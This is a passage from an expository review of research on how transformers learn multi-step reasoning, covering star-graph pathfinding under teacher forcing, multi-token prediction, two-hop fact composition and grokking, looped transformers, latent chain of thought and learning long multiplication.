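The network receives the nine edges in random order, then the start (7) and the target (8), and should output 7, 1, 6, 8. The intended chain of reasoning runs backwards from the target. The only edge into 8 comes from 6, the only edge into 6 comes from 1, and 1 is next to the start. The network has to complete this chain before it writes the second token.

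### How the supplied answer gives the path away

A language model normally trains by predicting each token from the correct tokens before it, whatever it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. It makes most of the path very easy to predict:

| Node to predict | Correct answer so far | What the network needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Nothing | Copy the start node |
| 1 | 7 | Choose between 4, 1 and 3 by tracing back from 8 |
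| 6 | 7, 1 | Find the only edge that leaves 1 |
| 8 | 7, 1, 6 | Find the only edge that leaves 6, or copy the target |

Longer arms only add more single lookups. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this computational shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The lookup gives the correct next node whenever the previous node is right, but at test time the model isn't given node 1.

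That leaves one token in the answer that can train the network to trace the path backwards. The network soon learns that this token is a neighbour of the start, so it can guess correctly one time in three. To do better, it needs the whole backward chain, because a single wrong step leads to an arbitrary node and the correct steps then do nothing to improve the prediction. If each of ten steps could be any of four operations, there would be about a million combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search is much shorter if a network tends to repeat the same operation, so the argument explains why learning might be hard but does not prove it must fail.

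### Evidence that training causes the failure

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer and a Mamba network from scratch, and fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 large. Each network trained on 200,000 graphs, with node names drawn from 100 numbers, and was tested on graphs with the same number and length of arms. All three networks got 48–50% of paths right with two arms, 19–20% with five and 8–10% with ten. Guessing an arm would give about the same accuracy, so the problem is visible even when the test graphs resemble the training graphs.

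Two checks rule out accumulated small errors as the main cause of the failure, although such errors are a common criticism of models that write one token at a time. When the researchers supplied the correct first node after the start, the small transformer wrote the rest almost perfectly, even on paths of length 40. When they supplied a random neighbour of the start instead, the networks followed that arm to its end at least 96% of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, whether or not it led to the target.

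A third experiment trained GPT-2 large on the first choice alone, with the rest of the path removed, and the model still performed at chance. The lookup therefore seems to hurt training by leaving the first choice as the only token that requires the backward chain, rather than by drawing the network into a bad solution. That one token provides too little training signal.

### Reversing the path or hiding the answer

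If the network writes the path backwards, as 8, 6, 1, 7, it has no choices to make, because each node has only one edge leading into it. The lookup that was harmful when the path was written forwards now solves the whole task. Reversing the path works very well, but the network never has to look ahead, and the designers must know which order is easier.

The other remedy, teacherless training, hides the correct prefix. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer tokens in the input with copies of one meaningless token, both in training and at test time. The network then has to find every node from the graph alone. In the example, 6 is one step back from the target and 1 is two steps back, so a network that has learned to find 6 needs only one more step to find 1. GPT-2 large did learn the later nodes first. Its accuracy with each method was as follows:

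| Graph | Ordinary training | Prefix hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes per path | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes per path | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes per path | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes per path | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Hiding the prefix is much less reliable than reversing the path. The small transformer learned only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba learned none. In most of these failures, the networks couldn't even fit the training data, probably because no easy rule was left for them to learn first.

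Masked diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order, can also avoid the problem. In tests with five arms, *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that an ordinary next-token model guessed the arm, but a diffusion model did so only when it was made to complete its answer in blocks from left to right.

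### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction still gives the model the correct prefix during training, but trains it to predict several upcoming tokens instead of only the next one. The network has several output layers on top of a shared body, and each predicts a token a different distance ahead. For instance, after the model reads the start node 7, one output layer must predict 1 and another must predict 6. The loss on the second prediction encourages the shared body to compute part of the backward chain.

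*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Networks trained to predict one extra token reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while those trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. At test time both kinds of network wrote one token at a time, using only the next-token output, so the difference came entirely from training.

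To test whether the method helps only by making the lookup less useful, Huang and colleagues used binary trees, in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so a lookup never determines the next step. Ordinary training began to work on these trees and improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings. It also helped on 3-SAT, where the network must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a formula is true. Accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 28% when the network predicted two tokens at a time and 87% when it predicted seven. On Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a total, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

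Huang and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, the extra prediction trains the first layer to attend to the target, and that the second layer can then find the node before it. Attention maps from an eight-layer transformer showed a similar pattern on larger graphs. The proof covers only three-node paths, where the missing node is the one before the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan expected ordinary training to manage paths this short, so the simplifications may partly explain why it fails in the two-layer network.

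### Missing subtasks as the cause

Arvid Frydenlund offers a different explanation in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Frydenlund agrees that the supplied prefix is excess supervision, which turns most of the path into single lookups, but argues that the network needs to learn from smaller versions of the problem, which the original task removes. On this account, blocking the lookup isn't necessary.

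The clearest evidence comes from varying the target. If the network sometimes has to find the arm containing 6 instead of 8, the first choice in those cases is only one step back from the target. The correct prefix is still provided, and the lookup still works for every later node. Even so, 16 of 20 networks trained this way learned to find the arm from its end node, on graphs with two to five arms and five nodes per path.

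Frydenlund used eight-layer transformers and generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million in all, so memorisation could not explain a failure. Without any change to the task, none of 40 runs beat chance. The changes that helped included these:

- Masking hides some nodes in the supplied prefix or replaces them with random ones, so the network often has to cross more than one edge.
- Ranking is a form of multi-token prediction. The network must score all the remaining nodes on the path in order, and score them above every other node.
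- Split trees add branches along the way to the target, so each training problem contains several similar choices. The test still uses star graphs.
- A sorted list makes the network write the nodes of the correct arm in numerical order before it writes the path. Neighbours in this list are usually not neighbours in the graph, so a single lookup doesn't produce it.

The table gives the share of runs in which a network got more than 95% of paths right on graphs with three arms. Each setting normally had five runs, so a difference of 20 percentage points corresponds to one run.

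| Change | 5 nodes per path | 7 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Masking and replacement | 80% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Ranking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Split trees | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied targets | 100% | 80% | not tested | not tested |
| Varied lengths, up to the number shown | 100% | 20% | 20% | not tested |
| Sorted list | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
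| Edges of each arm in order | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Every method failed as the graphs grew. Ranking succeeded on larger graphs than the others, but with three arms and 15 nodes per path, none of its five runs fully succeeded, although all beat chance. In the last row, only the input changes. The edges of different arms are still mixed together, but each arm's edges appear in order from the start outwards. The success of this ordering on short paths suggests that the causal mask causes part of the difficulty, because with shuffled edges the network must handle both possible orders of any two neighbouring edges.

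In one failed remedy, Frydenlund had networks begin by listing the first and last node of every arm in matching pairs. The networks learned to identify both sets of nodes, but they learned to pair them and solve the task in only 4 of 80 runs. To pair two nodes, a network only has to follow one arm from end to end, without choosing between arms. Frydenlund concludes that reconstructing an arm is the hard part, and that the task provides little evidence about planning.

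This account fits more of the evidence than the original one. It explains why removing the later nodes didn't help GPT-2 large, and why hiding the prefix worked from the target backwards. It doesn't explain why networks need smaller problems, which Frydenlund leaves open.

Altering the prefix during training can also help on tasks other than these graphs. In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) blended the correct tokens in written solutions with the model's own predictions during training. This raised the accuracy of seven language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points. These problems have no lookup as clear as the one in the graphs, so the gain may have a different cause.

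### How deep a search networks can discover

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the smaller problems by training each network on a single arm length, and trained it to predict only the first node after the start. A small eight-layer transformer could learn the task when each arm had three nodes after the start, but not when it had four, and adding layers or attention heads didn't help. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's main tests, and in Frydenlund's unmodified task, had four nodes after the start, so both were just beyond this limit. Small networks can therefore learn short searches without smaller problems, but they seem to need them once the search is more than about three steps deep.

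Much larger models got only a little further. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in its prompt but without writing out its reasoning. These figures are generous, because a model only had to do significantly better than guessing, in the statistical sense, for at least one number of arms. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better.

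The limit applies more to learning the method than to using it. Models trained on five-step problems did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps, while models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the backward search solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates. The networks that Saparov and colleagues trained on a mixture of short and long searches also reached a lookahead of 20, without writing anything down.

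The failure also depends on the graph being in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had networks memorise the edges of one huge star graph while learning the paths to some of its end nodes. The networks could then write the paths to the other end nodes, although next-token training gave them no more help with the first choice than when the graph was in the prompt. Their internal vectors for the nodes reflected distances in the whole graph, including between nodes that never appeared together in training. The researchers argue that these vectors turn a long series of lookups into something closer to a single comparison.

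### Efficient and inefficient search traces

Designers who train a network to write out its search must choose which search to teach. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) compares several on a shortest-path task. The graphs have up to seven layers of nodes, each edge has a weight, and the network must find the route from the first layer to the last with the lowest total weight. Before answering, it writes a trace, which is a list of partial routes with their total weights.

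Suppose S leads to A at a cost of 3 and to B at a cost of 1. A leads to C at a cost of 1, B leads to C at a cost of 2, and C leads to the goal T at a cost of 1. The efficient method, dynamic programming, finishes each layer before starting the next:

SA 3, SB 1, SAC 4, SBC 3, SBCT 4

Depth-first search gives a longer trace:

SA 3, SAC 4, SACT 5, SB 1, SBC 3, SBCT 4

Both find the route with the lowest total weight, but the second has to revise its route to T after finding a lower-weight route to C. In the experiments, the efficient traces averaged 33 steps and the depth-first traces 58. A third type, which extended routes in random order, averaged 43.

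Alberghi and colleagues trained three-layer transformers from scratch on each type of trace. When each network trained on 128 million tokens, the depth-first network was the most accurate on new graphs, followed by the efficient network and then the random one. This was despite the depth-first network seeing about a third fewer graphs, because its traces were longer. When every network trained on the same number of graphs, about 200,000, its lead over the efficient network was even larger.

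Length alone doesn't explain the advantage. The random traces were longer than the efficient ones but worked less well. Alberghi and colleagues also padded the efficient traces to an average of 65 steps by repeating some steps, but this didn't help and could reduce accuracy.

One proposed explanation is that depth-first traces are easier to learn one token at a time. Networks trained on depth-first traces gave higher probabilities to the tokens they chose, and those trained on random traces gave the lowest. In a depth-first trace, the next step often extends the route just written, whereas a layer-by-layer trace keeps returning to routes from further back. This makes the explanation plausible, but confidence and accuracy could also rise together because a network has learned its task well.

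## Combining two facts, and looped layers

In most of the tasks so far, the input contained everything the network needed. A language model also has to combine facts it learned during training that the question doesn't mention. Suppose it has learned from separate texts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. To complete the sentence "Barack's wife was born in", it has to look up Michelle, the bridge between the two facts, and then her year of birth. These two lookups are the intended chain. A network that was trained on the same sentence can skip them by memorising 1964 as the answer, but this shortcut doesn't help with any other question.

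### From memorising to combining

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied how a transformer moves from one method to the other. They generated 40,000 random facts, linking each of 2,000 entities to others through 20 of 200 possible relations. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact individually and on questions that combined two facts, but kept 5% of the facts out of these questions. For each question, the transformer received three tokens, corresponding to "Barack", "wife" and "born in", and had to predict the fourth.

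The in-distribution test used new combinations of the other 95% of facts. The out-of-distribution test combined two of the isolated facts, which the network had seen only individually.

In one run, the training data had 7.2 combined questions for each non-isolated fact. The network fitted these data after about 14,000 steps, and until then it never got more than 9.2% of the new in-distribution questions right. Its accuracy then kept rising and came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call improvement long after a network has fitted its training data "grokking". On the isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

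The network generalised sooner when the ratio of combined questions to single facts was higher. With a ratio of 18, it got 96.7% of new questions right before it had finished fitting the training data. However, that ratio covers about 95% of all the combined questions that these facts allow, so few were left to generalise to. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed gave the network more data but did not change how far generalisation lagged behind memorisation.

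Wang and colleagues explain grokking by how much each solution has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a network that memorises everything has to store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 combined ones. A network that does two lookups needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000. Weight decay, which keeps pushing weights towards small values during training, favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen earlier, as this explanation predicts.

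### Why the second lookup fails

The network needs two copies of a fact because its layers run in a fixed order. Using activation patching, Wang and colleagues found that the layers up to the fifth do the first lookup, leaving a vector at "wife" that represents Michelle. The layers above then look up her year of birth. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact stored only in the lower ones. Training pushes the upper layers to store a fact only if it comes second in some combined question, and the isolated facts never do. The network still found the right bridge when it failed on isolated facts.

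A comparison task supports this account. Deciding which of two entities is older also takes two facts, but the network can look up both at once, in the same lower layers. After grokking, the same kind of network could compare entities whose ages had never appeared in a comparison.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the two lookups separately. (They are a different group from the one that studied graph connectivity.) Their networks eventually answered questions in which an isolated fact came first and an ordinary one second, but never the reverse. In another experiment, they removed certain facts only from second place in the training questions. The network could still use those facts in first place but failed on questions that needed them in second place. These results confirm Wang and colleagues' explanation and show that the failure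 on isolated facts is specific to the second lookup.

Success when an isolated fact came first also depended on the data. The network succeeded when 80% of the facts were available for combinations, but not when 50% or 30% were. It also failed when the non-isolated facts no longer appeared on their own. Ye and colleagues call this success illusory because it relies on the network having learned similar vectors for the same entity in different contexts. "Illusory" seems too strong, since the network does find the right bridge and use it.

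They also found that a successful probe doesn't show that the network can combine facts. When they applied the network's own output layer to the vector at the first relation (the logit lens), they could read the right bridge 92% of the time while the network was still only memorising. As it learned to combine facts, its vectors for the same bridge became more alike across questions. In a more direct test, they moved such a vector into a different question. If the network then answered the new question as if it were about the original bridge, it was using the vector as an entity. This worked mainly in the middle layers, and almost never during the memorising stage.

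### Giving both lookups the same weights

If the upper layers lack the necessary facts, sharing weights should help, because a second pass through the same layers can use the same stored facts after the first pass has found the bridge. Sharing doesn't guarantee success, since the network must still represent the bridge in a form that the lookup accepts as input. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four, the network began to combine isolated facts, though much later than it combined the others.

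Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea much more thoroughly. Their networks reuse the same weights, as ALBERT does, but repeat a block of four GPT-2-style layers. The output of each pass becomes the input for the next, and the question enters only at the start. (The linear recurrent layers used for permutations instead repeat an update for each token.) Because repeated passes can make training unstable, Kohli and colleagues set the initial weights so that each pass at first leaves its input unchanged.

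The experiment used the same amounts of data as Wang and colleagues' run with a ratio of 7.2. With a single pass through the block, the network never learned to combine isolated facts. With two passes it learned to do so after about 7,000 epochs (runs through the training data), and with four passes after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes, stayed at zero accuracy.

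The looped networks went through three stages. They first memorised the training questions, then learned to combine the ordinary facts, and succeeded on isolated facts only after reaching near-perfect accuracy on the ordinary ones. The standard eight-layer network stopped at the second stage. On isolated facts, it computed the bridge only in its last layers, too late for a second lookup.

### Longer chains of facts

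Kohli and colleagues also tested length extrapolation, using questions that require following a chain of many facts. Their graph had 200 entities and 10 relations. They started training with single facts and two-step questions, and added questions one step longer whenever the network reached 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length. They either fixed the number of passes or drew it at random, between two and eight, for each training batch. Unlike in some earlier work, the number was never matched to the length of the question.

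Networks trained with more passes learned longer chains. The limit was 13 steps with six passes and 16 steps with eight. A network trained with a random number of passes reached around 20 steps. It needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four facts, but then learned chains of up to 19 with little further training, apparently because the hard part was finding a step it could reuse.

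None of the networks extrapolated when they used the same number of passes as in training. With extra passes at test time, the network trained with six passes reached 17 steps and the one trained with eight reached 24, but networks trained with four or fewer didn't benefit. Ordinary transformers with 8, 16 or 24 layers didn't extrapolate.

Part of the advantage of random passes came from the training data, because a network that learns longer chains also trains on them. When every network trained on chains of up to 12 steps, the random-pass and eight-pass networks both reached 19 steps, and the six-pass network reached 14.

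In an earlier version of the experiment, a shortcut made looped networks seem far more successful. Networks trained on chains of up to 40 steps did well on chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues suspected this and ran activation patching on a 60-step question, replacing each activation with one from an unrelated question. Only activations near the end of the chain had much effect on the answer, which showed that the network was using the last few relations and ignoring most of the others.

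This statistical shortcut works when a relation can lead from several entities to the same one. Two people may have been born in the same city, for example, and after that step the rest of the chain is identical for both. Over many steps such mergers add up, until the last relations almost determine the answer. Looping did not prevent the shortcut. The remedy was to change the data so that, in the final graph, each relation is a permutation of the entities. No two entities then lead to the same target through the same relation, so every step matters.

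*Beyond the Training Horizon*, a later study, gives causal evidence that looped networks can follow the intended chain on such graphs. It compares two designs, both trained on chains of up to 11 steps with feedback only on the final answer. In the first, which receives the question again at every pass, one position holds the current entity and each pass applies the next relation to it. In the second, which Kohli and colleagues used, each entity appears in turn at the position of the relation that leads to it. When the researchers replaced the entity at the fifth position of a 14-step question, the final answer changed to the one that follows from the new entity in 73% of cases.

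### How extra passes do harm

Beyond a certain number of passes, accuracy falls again, a problem known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the margin between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. This margin grew with each pass up to a peak, then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so extra passes could more easily make the answer wrong on the questions that needed the most passes. The margin shrank more slowly in networks trained with random numbers of passes.

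The results also depended heavily on chance. Kohli and colleagues trained a five-pass network with standard initial weights from five random starting points. One of the resulting networks solved longer chains when given extra passes and remained stable. Another was stable but did not improve with extra passes. The other three improved by varying amounts, then got worse with further passes.

For graph connectivity, Yang and colleagues calculated both ends of the useful range. The smallest sufficient number of passes depends only on the test graph, because information has to cross its largest connected piece. The upper limit, above which separate pieces start to look connected, depends on training too. It is approximately

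T(max) ≈ K + log₃( c / ln(1 + δ/κ) )

K is the number of passes in training, δ is the average error that remains after K passes of exact propagation, and κ is the average number of separate pieces in a training graph beyond the first. The value c depends on the test graph and on the threshold for calling two nodes connected. Each extra training pass raises the limit by at least one, since it also reduces δ. In experiments on random graphs with 128 nodes, accuracy rose and then fell as predicted.

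*Beyond the Training Horizon* gives another reason why networks that follow chains of facts fail, which is that an entity can remain readable after the network can no longer use it. In the design without repeated input, the logit lens still identified one entity correctly 97% of the time after extra passes, but the network's score for the next step had dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a fixed vector, estimated from the difference between fresh and old representations, raised the score to 0.70.

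In the other design, the stored current entity deteriorated on long questions. On 30-token questions, accuracy on steps 12 to 19 was 5.5%. It rose to 84% when the researchers replaced the stored entity with the one from the same question cut to 20 tokens. Neither design reliably recovered from a mistake, so even rare errors add up on long chains.

An update can also go too far in a useful direction. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Direction, Wrong Step*, found this in Huginn and Ouro, two families of looped language models trained on ordinary text. They took the change that one pass makes to the network's internal state and applied only a fraction α of it. The effect on the score of the right answer is approximately

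gain(α) ≈ Aα + Qα²

A is the initial slope and Q describes how the slope changes. With A = 1 and Q = −1.5, for example, the full step lowers the score by 0.5, but a quarter of it raises the score by about 0.16. Such overshooting occurred in all nine combinations of model and task. In four of them, taking a quarter of the step raised the score instead of lowering it in 72% to 83% of the selected cases.

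This does more to identify a cause than to provide a fix. Guo and colleagues needed the right answer to find the harmful updates, and they measured the gain immediately, without running the remaining passes from the corrected state.

### Stopping rules and random numbers of passes

One remedy is to stop the network at the right time. An existing rule stops it when the predicted probabilities hardly change between passes. Kohli and colleagues found that this rule often stopped too early, because a prediction can be steady but still uncertain. They also required the prediction to have low entropy, which matched the number of passes to the length of the chain much better.

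Training with a random number of passes had already helped on LEGO. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, tested how reliably this method works. They looped a three-layer block, trained it on problems of length 1 to 19, and tested it on lengths 20 to 60. The tasks were binary addition, a bracket task, listing the different symbols in a sequence, and copying a sequence. Each set-up had 18 or 32 runs. The learned schedule in the last row of the table adjusts the probability of stopping at each pass according to the resulting loss.

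| Passes in training | Addition | Brackets | Different symbols | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 18% | 52% | 24% | 33% |
| Same as the length | 14% | 34% | 65% | 44% |
| Length plus or minus up to 5 | 30% | 85% | 69% | 54% |
| Learned | 39% | 93% | 78% | 41% |

These are average accuracies on the longer problems, with each network using its own rule for when to stop. On the bracket task, the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points with the number of passes equal to the length, even when the researchers picked the best number of passes for each problem afterwards. With the learned schedule it was under 4. Some runs with fixed schedules extrapolated well and others failed just beyond the training lengths, although their in-distribution accuracy was similar.

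Copying is the exception. The learned schedule also made the runs very consistent on this task, but their results were worse than those of runs with random passes. Kuo and colleagues suggest that training at several nearby depths averages out the peculiarities of each depth. This makes the result more stable, but a stable method may not work on longer problems.

Another approach is to design the loop so that its internal state reaches a fixed point, which further passes leave unchanged. Extra passes then do no harm. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proved that a looped network that receives its input only once can't have fixed points that depend strongly on that input. A network can have stable and suitably varied fixed points if it receives the input again at each pass and normalises its state outside the main block. Experiments on chess, sudoku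 and running totals agreed with the theory.

Kohli and colleagues tried supplying the input again on chains of facts, but it did not stop overthinking. One reason may be that Labovich's result also requires the normalisation. Another may be that a stable state is not enough if the network has settled on the wrong entity.

### Steps taken in hidden vectors

A network can also take intermediate steps without putting them into words, by producing a series of hidden vectors instead of written steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined CODI, which trains one network to work both ways. As a "teacher", the network writes out every step. As a "student", it produces six hidden vectors and then answers. Training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

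The task was a chain of multiplications modulo 50. Each step multiplied the previous result by the next input and added 1. From the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the network should get 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and then 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which is 42 modulo 50.

On these two-step problems, a three-layer network did form the intermediate result, and the logit lens could read it throughout the hidden steps. When Liang and Pan replaced the activation just before the first hidden vector with one from a problem that had a different intermediate result, the network gave the other problem's answer 90% of the time. The same replacement at the fifth hidden vector almost never had this effect, although the intermediate result was still readable there. The last input reached the answer position directly, by a separate route.

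With three steps, most networks formed both intermediate results in order. With four or more steps, including chains of 31, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. The pattern was the same with anywhere from one to 20 hidden vectors.

The arithmetic helps to explain why. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 and adding 1 turns 3, 8 and 13 all into 31, so the network no longer needs to know which of them it had. About 59% of the possible inputs share a factor with 50 and erase some information in this way. A network can therefore do fairly well with the most recent inputs and a rough summary of the rest, just as the last few relations were enough in Kohli and colleagues' first graph. With a prime modulus, no step erases anything. The table shows the accuracy of the same small network with three kinds of training, averaged over sequences of up to 32 tokens:

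| Modulus | Written steps | Hidden vectors | No steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 9% | 5% |
| 47 (prime) | 91% | 8% | 2% |
| 46 | 94% | 17% | 6% |
| 48 | 100% | 91% | 46% |
| 50 | 100% | 44% | 26% |

Hidden vectors helped most where the calculation erased the most information. This seems to matter more than whether the number is prime or composite, which is how Liang and Pan describe the divide. The number 46 is 2 × 23, and multiplying by an even number erases only whether the previous result was odd or even. The remainder after division by 23 survives unless the input is 23, so 46 behaves almost like a prime. A second task, which replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables, showed the same pattern when the researchers varied how many tables merged different states.

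Writing out the steps gave much higher accuracy for every modulus, though accuracy fell here too, to 29% for the prime 43. Oddly, a three-layer network trained without any steps sometimes formed all the intermediate results on five-step problems, which the network with hidden vectors did not. A five-layer network showed hardly any of them. A network given extra room for intermediate steps therefore may not use it for the steps its designers intended.

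### Whether looping makes the intended chain likelier

Looping makes the intended chain more likely for facts that training never combined. Ordinary transformers stayed at zero accuracy however long they trained, while all the networks with two or more passes learned to combine such facts. A good explanation is that the second lookup needs facts that only shared weights make available to it.

Looping lets a network follow longer chains step by step, but doesn't reliably make it do so. Kuo and colleagues compared runs with the same architecture and similar in-distribution accuracy, and only some of them extrapolated. A looped network also takes a shortcut when the data allow one. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, networks that received their input at every pass formed nearly every intermediate entity on graphs made of permutations. On multiplication modulo 50, the same design gave right answers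 on chains longer than those in training, but its intermediate results were barely readable.

Removing the shortcut from the data doesn't ensure that a network will learn the chain instead. With prime moduli, where every step matters, Kohli and colleagues' design didn't extrapolate in any case tested, and the other did so only for 11, the smallest. On permutation graphs, the first design extrapolated in three of six configurations and the second in all six. The two also differ in normalisation, masking and how they choose the number of passes, so the comparison can't show which difference made the second more reliable.

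## Training on written steps: multiplication and arithmetic expressions

On chains of modular multiplication, networks that wrote out every step did far better than networks that did the steps internally. Researchers have also used written steps to teach networks ordinary long multiplication, sometimes removing the steps before training ends.

To multiply 4732 by 6815, a person can work from right to left. Each digit of the answer comes from a running sum, made up of the products of certain digit pairs and a carry from the digit before:

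| Digit, from the right | Products of digit pairs | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2×5 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2nd | 2×1 + 3×5 = 17 | 1 | 18 | 8 |
| 3rd | 2×8 + 3×1 + 7×5 = 54 | 1 | 55 | 5 |
| 4th | 2×6 + 3×8 + 7×1 + 4×5 = 63 | 5 | 68 | 8 |
| 5th | 3×6 + 7×8 + 4×1 = 78 | 6 | 84 | 4 |
| 6th | 7×6 + 4×8 = 74 | 8 | 82 | 2 |
| 7th | 4×6 = 24 | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| 8th | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |

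The answer is 32,248,580. If a(i) and b(j) are the digits of the two numbers, counted from 0 on the right, then

running sum(k) = carry(k − 1) + Σ over i + j = k of a(i) × b(j)

The last digit of the running sum goes into the answer, and the remaining digits become the next carry. The intended chain has eight steps, because each running sum needs the carry from the previous one.

### Matching familiar calculations

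Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Faith and Fate* that language models solve such problems by matching pieces of them to calculations in their training data. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, which covered most problems up to a certain size. The model was almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on written steps, and when they continued training long after accuracy levelled off.

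To test the matching idea, they represented each written solution as a graph that links every intermediate value to the values it came from. They counted how often each piece of a solution occurred in the training data. Pieces of solutions with right answers occurred much more often than pieces of solutions with wrong answers.

This is a correlation, as Dziri and colleagues acknowledge, and their method may produce part of it automatically. They counted the steps the model wrote, including its mistakes. The training solutions contain no mistakes, so a wrong step cannot match anything in them.

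Dziri and colleagues' evidence about single digits is easier to interpret. The last digit of a product can be calculated exactly from the last digits of the two numbers, while the first digit can only be estimated from their first digits. They calculated how much information each part of the input gives about each part of the answer, and found that models learned these simple relationships even when the whole answer was wrong.

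They also gave a theoretical reason to expect failure on long problems. Even rare errors add up over many steps, as they do in repeated flip-flop reads. But the argument assumes a fixed error rate, so it doesn't rule out training that makes errors much rarer.

The accuracies of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are now only of historical interest. Dziri and colleagues' broader suggestion that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks has become less convincing for multiplication of a fixed size. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites work that raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit by five-digit problems from 0% to 99.9%, partly by writing the answer in reverse and starting with short problems. Even a tiny transformer can learn four-digit multiplication if it gets help with the intermediate results.

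### Where ordinary training stalls

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit multiplication problems, without any intermediate steps. The model wrote each answer from right to left, the order in which carries arise, and got about 1% of the answers right.

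The network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leading digit, and later the third from the right. It never learned the other four. Those four are hard because each depends on many pairs of digits. In the example, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products from its own column and, through the carry, six more from the columns before it. The fifth depends on 13 of the 16 pairs. The leading digit depends on all 16 in principle, but the sizes of the two numbers nearly determine it.

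Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a problem at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer to see which inputs the network used. Some input digits that should have affected the middle digits of the answer had little effect on them. The middle digits were the only remaining source of error, so training kept adjusting the network to correct them, but the error stopped falling. A network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer stalled in the same way. A much larger network may still do better, since Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%.

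The stalled solution is an incomplete algorithm rather than a shortcut. A statistical shortcut gives right answers on the training distribution, but this network solved only about 1% of even its training problems. Its rules for the rightmost digits are correct. It apparently learned an approximation for the middle digits, because it got 81% of all digits right, while four perfect digits and four random guesses would give only 55%. The network resembles the small networks that learned the parity of a permutation and guessed the rest.

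### Removing the written steps gradually

The same two-layer network reached 100% on 1,000 new problems when Bai and colleagues trained it with implicit chain of thought, a method from earlier work. Training starts with complete written solutions. For 4732 × 6815, the steps would be

23,660 + 47,320 (total 70,980) + 3,785,600 (total 3,856,580) + 28,392,000

with all the digits reversed. After each pass through the training data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps. By the end, the network saw only the problem and the answer, so it had to do the whole calculation internally. Training took 13 passes.

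The successful network responded to all the digits it should. A probe could also read the running sum much more accurately from its second layer than from the stalled network's. Attention maps suggest how the successful network computes this sum. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. When the network writes a digit, the second layer collects the products it needs from those positions. For the third digit in the example, it would collect 2×8, 3×1 and 7×5, along with the products that determine the carry.

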